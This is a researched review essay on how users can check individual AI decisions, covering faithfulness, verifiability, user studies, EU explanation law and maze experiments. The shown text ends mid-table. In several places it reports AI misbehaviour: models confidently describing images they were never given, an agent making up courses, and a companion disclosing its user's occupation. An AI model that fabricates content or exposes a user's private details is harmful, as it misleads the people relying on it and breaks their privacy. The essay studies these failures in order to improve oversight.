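# What interpretability must provide for users to verify a model's individual decisions

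## What it means to check a single decision

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. One use for it is checking a model's individual answers, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a reply to a question. A person who receives such an answer has to accept or reject it, and an account of how the model arrived at it might help. Experiments on whether these accounts do help have given mixed results, which are hard to interpret without first defining what checking an answer involves.

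Suppose a physician has a program that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The program takes in at most a second and a half of signal and labels the beat as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. It labels the beat on the screen "supraventricular ectopic", an extra beat that starts in the upper part of the heart. The physician can act on that label, ask for more tests, or disregard it. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface for this task, with a model that classified 98% of its test beats correctly. That accuracy was measured across some 20,000 beats, whereas the physician is judging a single one.

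Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term "AI-advised decision making" for cases where a model makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. The person considers the details of the case and the recommendation. The system may also show a reliability score, an explanation, both, or neither. A reliability score is a number for how often the model is right, either over all cases or over cases like this one. Here, "decision" means the model's output for one input, not the person's final choice. Checking a decision means finding out whether that output is correct, or whether it rests on acceptable grounds.

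### Three questions about one answer

The physician might want to know any of these things about the label:

- Is it correct?
- Did the model reach it on sound and permitted grounds?
- Would it hold if the case were slightly different?

Whether a decision is correct depends on the patient's condition, which the physician may be able to determine without learning anything about the model. The doctors who labelled the heartbeat data had seen the beats before and after each one, while the model receives only a single beat. A physician who checks the rest of the recording therefore has evidence that was not in the model's input.

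The question about grounds concerns the model. Supraventricular beats tend to be narrow, so narrowness would be a sensible basis for that label. The physician can test whether the model relies on narrowness by stretching the beat on the screen, which should push the output towards "normal" if it does. In the worked example that accompanies the interface, stretching the beat has this effect. Grounds must be permitted as well as sound, because some predict well but still should not be used. A lender's model might forecast defaults more accurately by using an applicant's sex, but the applicant could still reasonably object.

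The physician can test whether a label is stable by making a small change that leaves the beat medically the same and seeing whether the label flips. But a label that never changes is no better than an unstable one, because it should change when the evidence does. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether models' answers change with the evidence. They replaced the picture in each of 40 medical questions with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, but a drop that large suggests the model was often not following the image.

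### How the answers come apart

A model can be right for the wrong reason. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The team scored models by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image ranks above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images from those two sites by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and neural networks could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on images from both sites scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images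 from Indiana.

Suppose the model flags a Mount Sinai patient who does have pneumonia. The answer is correct, but it may be based partly on the hospital, which is not a sound ground for a diagnosis. The model might have given a different answer if the same lungs had been X-rayed in Indiana. A colleague who checked only the diagnosis would find nothing wrong.

Newer models that take both text and images show a stranger version of this by describing images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked the leading models of late 2025 questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Across six standard benchmarks, four of the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without images. The descriptions and the reasoning built on them looked no different from those the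 models produced for real images, so a user could not have caught the fault by reading them.

Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that cut the rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The method also made the models sometimes decline to answer about good images. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, similar to a clinic mixing up two patients' scans.

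Poor grounds and instability often occur together, but not always. Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. With the picture removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling the answer options reduced this to 32.0%, but did not reduce accuracy when the picture was included. So at least part of the above-chance accuracy without the picture depended on the order of the options, and a user who had reordered them might have noticed this.

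The opposite failure is a wrong answer with a plausible reason. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that judges whether a film review is favourable. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The model outputs "positive" and highlights the praise. The highlighted phrases are positive and reasonable to weigh, so a reader who looks only at them will wrongly agree with the model.

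### Where the question comes from

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word and gave inconsistent reasons for wanting interpretability. He argued that people ask for an interpretation when the score a model is trained to maximise leaves out something they care about. If trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, an accurate model would be trustworthy without any explanation. But a person deciding when to overrule a model needs to know "for which examples it is right" as well as how often it is right.

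Lipton retold a case that shows why accuracy on past data can mislead. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk. Lipton also warned about explanations produced after the fact to satisfy an audience, and compared them with college admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" and hide racial discrimination.

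In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody has managed to specify some part of the problem. For example, no one can list every way a complex system might fail or fully define fairness. They distinguished incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can often quantify and reason about. They saw no need for explanation where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that a system works, and gave sorting mail by postal code as an example.

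"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" criticized the field for judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of test. In the most demanding, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether the explanation helps them, for instance to spot errors. A cheaper kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The cheapest involves no people and scores explanations on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features they mention. A good score on a stand-in is useful only if earlier work with people has shown that the stand-in tracks what they need.

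*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) renews the call for interpretability methods to yield claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### Explanations, trust and reliance

A global explanation describes how a model works in general, while a local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of a particular loan application, the example Doshi-Velez and Kim use. Someone checking a single decision will mostly see local explanations. The most common type is feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a weight for its influence on the output. For a loan, the result might be a list with "income" and "late payments" at the top. For text or images, it is usually a heat map that colours in the influential words or regions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that a heat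 map is a claim about what mattered, and that it can be false even though it can look like a direct view into the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfect faithfulness to stay out of reach and wanted researchers to measure degrees of it. Measuring it is still hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language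 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Verifiability, which is separate from faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation lets a user establish whether the answer is right or wrong with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, the full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but no physician could check a diagnosis with it. Of the three questions, faithfulness matters most for the one about grounds, and verifiability for the one about correctness.

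Trust is a user's attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the user adopts the model's answer. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily the two are confused in research on explainable AI (XAI). It compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust, one by counting how often people followed the model's prediction and the other with a survey scale. Explanations raised "trust" in the first experiment and left it unchanged in the second, and these results are compatible if the experiments measured different things. The paper also cites an older study in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

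*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A user who accepts all the advice of a very accurate model will usually be right without having checked any of it.

### Who does the checking

The physician has training, other evidence about the patient, and the authority to overrule the model, but often lacks time. At the bedside, an explanation that takes ten minutes to absorb may be useless, however faithful it is.

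A person refused a loan, by contrast, cannot overrule the decision, and the lender has already acted on it. Whether the forecast was correct may never be known, since nobody observes whether a person repays a loan they did not get. The applicant can still dispute the grounds for the refusal. Lipton argued that this requires an explanation made of statements that could turn out to be false, and some way of changing the decision if they do. "Your file shows three late payments" meets the first condition, but "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" is too vague to be shown false.

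*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers and regulators may care more about a model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs, while a layperson wants to know about their own case.

Lay users of a chatbot both make the choice and live with the result, often without the knowledge to judge the answer. Most of the experimental evidence also comes from non-experts. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. The findings therefore help somewhat in understanding chatbot users but may not apply to physicians.

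Chatbots have made the problem of checking larger and harder. According to Asadi and colleagues, more than 230 million people bring health questions to AI systems. The heartbeat program can output only four labels, and its user can read the trace, whereas a language model may return a page of prose with a dozen claims on a subject the user asked about because they did not know it. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), users overestimated how accurate a language model's answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

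Work that looks finished may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares conversations in which its model Claude produces an artifact, meaning a finished piece of work, with those in which it does not. When there was an artifact, users gave more detailed initial instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. These differences are small, and some users may have checked the work outside the chat.

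## What users need to know about a decision

Much of the evidence about what people want from explanations comes from those who build AI products rather than those who use them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Most were data scientists, and their models assessed credit risk, for example, or predicted which patients were likely to die.

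Many of the interviewees said they could not validate a model using aggregate statistics alone. One, a physician, also worried about "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critically ill patient, which high overall accuracy can hide. Teams therefore checked what the model did in individual cases where they knew how it should behave.

Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, to find out why a model gave a particular output, and they were often uneasy about the results. One found that LIME gave very different answers from run to run. SHAP was consistent, but the same interviewee noted that it still produced only an estimate. If the reasons for a loan refusal change each time someone asks for them, nobody can use them to check the refusal.

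Interviewees said that people who received a model's outputs mostly asked for explanations when the stakes were high or the output was unwelcome. Bank sales staff wanted to know why the model had declined a loan so that they could turn it into an approval, which is a different question from whether the refusal was right. Doctors wanted to see the few factors they always look at, not a ranking of 200 features. A design manager thought seeing inside the model mattered less than being able to "perturb it, to ask it questions".

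### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, expressed users' needs as questions. They reviewed the techniques for explaining models, wrote down the questions that each could answer, and asked 20 designers and related staff at IBM which of these came up among the users of their products. The resulting "question bank" has nine categories. A refused loan illustrates them:

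| Category | What someone might ask about the loan | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does this score mean, and how should I use it? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often is the model right? | Accuracy figures, confidence scores |
| How | What does the model weigh in general? | Global feature weights, rules |
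| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? | Feature attribution, similar cases |
| Why not | Why did it not approve her? | A similar applicant with a different result |
| What if | What would it do if she earned more? | Changing the input and watching the output |
| How to be that | What is the least she would have to change to get approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much could change without affecting the refusal? | Rules that hold around this case |

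No category covers whether a particular output is correct, because the bank began with questions that existing techniques could answer. "Why" questions are about the reasons for a decision, and the last three categories are about its stability. "Performance" comes closest to covering correctness, but it mostly covers average correctness.

The interviews yielded 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, of which 124 fitted the bank. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be generally useful. Liao and colleagues used the remaining 24 to add new kinds of question, such as how a system changes over time, what a term means, and what results other users got.

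The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top. Users tended to ask them after a surprise, so they usually also wanted to know why the model hadn't given the answer they expected. The available tools were poor at answering that second question. Several designers who worked on text models said that highlighting the influential keywords did not explain an error. In another designer's tool for managing sales stock, LIME might attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

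Counterfactual questions ranked low, and the designers mentioned only three that users had asked. This is weak evidence that users would not benefit from the answers, because few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Several designers saw uses for such explanations when they considered the idea, such as letting a supply chain manager adjust a recommendation and see the effect on cost.

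Performance repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. Designers hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users find them hard to interpret and a model may do worse on a customer's data than on the test data. They also dismissed confidence scores as hard to act on. One designer said that people do not normally state how confident they are, and called a 67% confidence figure "a stupid and hard to use metric".

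All of this came from designers at one company reporting what they thought their users needed, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of demand. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) developed it into a design method in which a team collects its users' questions and then uses a guide to choose techniques that can answer them.

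### Asking the users themselves

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants' knowledge of birds ranged from slight to professional, and their knowledge of AI varied just as widely. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers first asked participants what they wanted to know, then showed them explanations.

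Eight of the 20 wanted the app to display its confidence. One said they could not gauge how correct an answer was without a percentage. Another would have been content with a warning that the match might not be exact, or with a vaguer answer that named only the bird's family. This seems to contradict the IBM designers, who complained that users did not know what to do with a score. The designers may have misjudged their users, or birdwatchers may want different things from business customers. But giving a vaguer answer when the app is unsure would address the designers' complaint.

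Four participants wanted the app to give more detailed answers so that they could verify them. When several birds sing at once, users cannot tell which sound led to which name, so one participant wanted the app to mark the relevant seconds of the recording. Others wanted it to specify the type of song or call. With that information, a user can replay the clip, compare it with a reference recording and decide whether the name is right. This requires no knowledge of the model and takes far less effort than identifying the bird unaided.

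Four users had already tried to fool the app with other sounds, such as bird impersonations, and two had trimmed recordings or removed the location to see whether the answer changed. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which pathologists received tools for refining an image search. The pathologists often used them instead to test the algorithm and to work out whether a mistake was the AI's or their own.

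The researchers then showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar training photos, named concepts such as "long beak", and matching parts of birds. Participants preferred the concepts and the matching parts, which resembled the way birders explain an identification to each other. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's model and had invented the explanations, so these preferences show only which formats people find natural. One participant said a heat map would raise their confidence if the AI was "looking at the right things", but a heat map could look plausible in this way even if it misrepresented what the model had used.

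Fourteen people wanted explanations to help them get better at identifying birds, while seven said they would use them to decide when to believe the app. Nearly everyone said they were curious about how the AI worked, but half would not have gone far out of their way to find out. Most people will probably not use a check that requires them to open a separate report.

### Language models and agents

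Newer studies cover agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and writing code. The user usually judges the finished product, but any of the steps could contain an error.

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched people try commercial agents. One participant noticed that the agent Manus had made up courses despite searching the web, and would have preferred it to say "I don't know" or link to a place with the information. Others were surprised when agents made slides by writing code. The researchers concluded that users cannot effectively oversee an agent when it uses tools unfamiliar to them.

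People with technical backgrounds want records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combines interviews and a survey of software practitioners who use agents. Four interviewees considered agents transparent, three considered them partly transparent, and six did not consider them transparent. In the survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions, and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build systems of several cooperating agents also wanted to know which actions the agents had taken, why, and how the agents had chosen their tools.

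A log of every action may be of little use to someone who cannot read it, and some people do not want one. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes users of AI companions who chose out of respect not to look at their companion's records. Yet one user intervened as soon as her companion disclosed her occupation in a public forum. The paper recommends that designers focus on showing users the records a system keeps about them and any actions that affect the outside world. This is a sensible minimum for a lay user, but a programmer who has to answer for an agent's code would need more.

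There is still little evidence on agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that oversight research in its field has mostly dealt with conventional AI. A team that wants to know what its own users need could use the interview protocol from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Participants think aloud while they use ChatGPT to answer a factual question, rate their confidence in the answer from 1 to 7, and then say what would make them more confident.

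### What interpretability research can supply

Some interpretability researchers now think their field has paid too little attention to who will use its results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers should judge their work partly by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. At a 2025 workshop on this theme, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

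A table in their paper matches audiences with the outputs they need. AI developers need analyses of individual data points and methods for changing a model's behaviour. Engineers who deploy models need explanations of errors, and policymakers need summaries of whole systems. Domain experts, such as clinicians, need explanations tied to the features of their field. End users, who must decide whether to trust or override an output, need a "high-level rationale in human terms" and an interface for steering the model.

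The table reflects the researchers' judgement rather than a survey of those audiences, but it fits what the doctors and birdwatchers asked for. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features rather than which pixels were active. Current methods often produce findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which would not help even a developer looking for a fault. The researchers call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck.

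They also identify two practical barriers. Most methods require detailed knowledge of model internals and of specialised software, which few people outside the field have. Most also require access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the developers of many leading models keep private. Users of these models cannot run the analysis themselves. The developer could run it and share the result, but users would then have to trust the developer for the explanation as well as for the answer.

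### What the law requires

Someone refused a loan faces the same difficulty, and usually learns only what the law requires the lender to disclose. In the European Union, the applicant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Where the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

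A credit agency that sells scores to lenders may itself be making automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The ruling mostly prevents agencies from arguing that they decided nothing.

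In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The agency that made the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score, which suggested her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false and asked the CJEU whether she had a right to verify it.

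That court's expert had proposed a demanding standard, under which the agency would disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. It would also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could confirm that all this was accurate.

The CJEU gave her a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could contest the result. A complex formula does not meet this standard by itself. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which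 decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, so a merely plausible explanation of the score would not be enough. The person concerned may still be unable to confirm that the explanation is true. When trade secrets are involved, the authority or court may be the only one able to confirm it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

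The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for the person using a model and the person affected by it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the outputs, and disregard or override them. Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of a model's output.

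The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed the Act's dates of application in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products. Article 86 was not deferred, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date set by *Article 113*. However, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were deferred to December 2027, so how much an applicant can obtain under Article 86 before then is open to dispute. For high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, the Act will bind operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

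### Requirements for a means of checking

The following list combines what people asked for with what the law grants them. People do not always know what would help them, so users could still misjudge decisions with a tool that meets every requirement. The tests are suggestions for applying each requirement to a particular tool.

1. The tool gives information about the output in question as well as the model's average performance, which Hong and colleagues found that practitioners considered insufficient. It fails if a probable error and a routine success look the same on the screen.
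2. Users can act on any statement of uncertainty, which was the designers' objection to confidence scores in the interviews by Liao and colleagues. Ask users what they would do differently at 60% confidence and at 95%.
3. The tool points to the evidence for its answer, like the marked seconds of birdsong that a participant requested from Kim and colleagues. A user should be able to find that evidence and judge it without relying on the model.
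4. A user who expected a different answer can find out why the model did not give it, the "why not" question of Liao and colleagues. Test this on known errors, where highlighted keywords tend to fail.
5. The user can change the input and see the new output, as some Merlin users already did by trimming their recordings.
6. The explanation uses the concepts of the user's own field, as Orgad and colleagues recommend. Someone with no training in machine learning should be able to restate it correctly.
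7. The same case receives the same explanation every time, and trivial changes to the case do not alter it. Orgad and colleagues call this reliability, and LIME failed it for one of the practitioners whom Hong and colleagues interviewed.
8. The explanation describes the process that the model actually applied, as the CJEU requires of credit agencies. If it names one factor as decisive, changing that factor should change the output.
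9. Checking fits into the user's work. One of the designers interviewed by Liao and colleagues said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow broken. The tool fails if checking an answer takes longer than working it out from scratch.
10. The check works with the access that its users really have. If it needs the weights of a closed model, someone independent of the developer should be able to confirm the result.
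11. An agent leaves a lasting record of its actions and of what it accessed, which more than half of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted in some form. Pick a claim in the finished work and see whether the user can trace it to the step that produced it.
12. A person affected by a decision can learn how far different data would have changed it, as the CJEU suggested. They should be able to tell whether correcting a mistake in their file would have reversed the result.
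13. A person affected can also learn what part the model played and what the main elements of the decision were, as Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides. The explanation should contain at least one statement that the person could show to be false.

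## When an explanation makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify whether the answer is right. They were trying to explain conflicting experimental results. In some experiments, people given an AI's advice and explanations did better than people working alone, but never better than the AI, which was far more accurate than they were. They may have improved simply by following the AI more often. In other experiments, explanations made no difference. In a few, the team outperformed both the person and the AI, which researchers call complementary performance.

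To be right more often than either they or the AI would be alone, users have to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Without an explanation, the only sure way to tell these apart is to solve the problem themselves, and then the AI has saved them no work. So a useful explanation has to make checking an answer less work than solving the problem. Knowing that a loan model gave most weight to income does not do this, because the user still can't tell whether the applicant will repay.

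Checkable answers can be valuable even when most of them are wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let users tell whether it is right. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without the AI accepts its correct answers and classifies the remaining images themselves, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Someone who would be right 50% of the time reaches 55%. This calculation assumes that the check never fails and that people do as well on the images the AI got wrong as on the others.

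### Mazes and certificates

The theory's main example is a maze. A user asks an AI whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes" and draws a path. Finding a route can mean exploring every dead end, but checking the drawn path only requires following it from start to end. If the path crosses no wall, the answer is right, whether the AI found the exit this way or guessed and drew the path afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, though this view remains in dispute.

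They compare the path to a certificate in computer science. Some problems, called NP-complete, probably take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, yet a proposed solution is quick to check. One is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can confirm that a given colouring works by checking each link. That colouring is a certificate that the answer is "yes".

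This kind of check can confirm an answer, but a failed check does not show that the answer is wrong. If the path a model draws through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that the explanation is bad, but another route may exist, and the model may still be right that the maze can be solved. A model that says the maze can't be solved has no path to draw. The same problem comes up outside puzzles. A passage in a reference work can confirm that two drugs interact, but failing to find such a passage does not show that they are safe together.

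A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the user wants to know which is nearest. The AI names one and draws a path to it. The path proves that this exit is reachable but gives no information about the other two, so Fok and Weld expect it not to help. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. That seems too optimistic, because users could compare the three paths but could not rule out that the AI had missed a shortcut. Partial help may still be enough, and Fok and Weld suggest that showing 90% of a path could save enough effort to be worthwhile. They did not test any of these conjectures.

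The same type of explanation, such as highlighted text, can help users check one answer but not another. Suppose a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. The highlighted praise in the film review described earlier is not enough, because the reviewer's verdict depends on the whole text, including the parts the model did not highlight. Designers can test whether highlights are sufficient by asking whether someone who saw only the highlights could be sure of the answer. Users who do not trust the source will have to check that too.

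### The evidence from 29 tasks

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments. For each, they recorded whether the explanation let users verify the answer and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance.

| Could users verify the answer? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or fraud |
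| No | Unclear | 3 | Judging sentiment, logic questions, classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |

In the three unclear cases, the team beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. One of these tasks used logic questions from the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has since used such questions with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5.

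The pattern is very unlikely to be luck. Leaving out the unclear cases, someone who labelled five of the 26 remaining tasks "verifiable" at random would have a 1 in 65,780 chance of picking exactly the five successes. The main concern is that Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation had helped could have made it look more verifiable. Many of the labels are hard to dispute (no list of factors can settle whether a defendant will reoffend, for example), but other tasks could reasonably have been labelled either way.

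Two studies of reading comprehension illustrate this. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer about a long text they had not read in full. The arguments did not help, and this is one of the 21 failures. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words while chatting with an unreliable language model. This counts as a success with verification. Chatting lets users ask follow-up questions and look for inconsistencies, but someone who had not seen the results might well have given both studies the same label, or expected two opposing arguments to be easier to check than an unreliable chatbot.

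The successes are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Bowman and colleagues' participants beat the model by about ten percentage points on both the story questions and specialised exam questions. But each task's result comes from four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who had outperformed the model without help. The study also tested free conversation rather than a fixed explanation. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people's own knowledge had probably contributed to earlier positive results of this kind.

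*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested the kind of factual question that should suit the theory best. Participants saw or heard an answer with supporting text from Wikipedia and could only accept or reject it. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly half the time. Among the groups that heard the answers, all three kinds of supporting text worked better than a confidence score. But nobody answered the questions without the model's help, so the study cannot show that people did better with the model than they would have alone. The researchers also removed questions where the answer was right but the text failed to justify it, which made the explanations look more reliable than they would be in use. Even so, the supporting text sometimes led people to accept wrong answers.

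*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) reports another success, in which experts and novices played the trivia game Quizbowl with an AI teammate. According to González and colleagues, the players saw the model's confidence, highlighted words and influential training examples. Fok and Weld label highlighted words as unverifiable in most of the other rows. They can reply that the task matters more than the type of explanation, but that gives them more freedom in assigning the labels.

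Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory itself. They argue that a perfectly rational person who has the model's input and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two, because it contains no further information. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't use all the information they have, and they need not reveal the answer to do so. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong might prompt a doctor to rely more on her own examination. This account also covers mazes, because a maze already contains its path and drawing the path only saves the search.

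Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two of the experiments in the table. In one, explanations barely changed people's accuracy at judging sentiment. In the other, which Fok and Weld count as a failure, heat maps raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive hotel reviews by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7 points, even though random highlights cannot verify anything, so explanations can improve accuracy without verification. But the AI in this experiment was much more accurate than the people, and the human-AI team did not surpass it. Accuracy would also have risen if the highlights just made people follow the AI more often. The result is therefore a weak objection to a theory about complementary performance, but a fair one to the broader claim that only verifiable explanations are useful.

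### Experiments that varied the cost of checking

A better test changes how hard an answer is to check and keeps everything else the same. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five experiments on 731 people recruited online. They proposed that people over-rely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a mistake. If so, over-reliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving.

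Participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested one and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in pilot tests. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or written out as a list of moves. After practising with feedback, each person did 30 mazes without it, or 15 if the mazes were large. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

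The table gives the main results as estimates on the scale of a statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first, and a difference is credible if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against drawn path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only, against drawn path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
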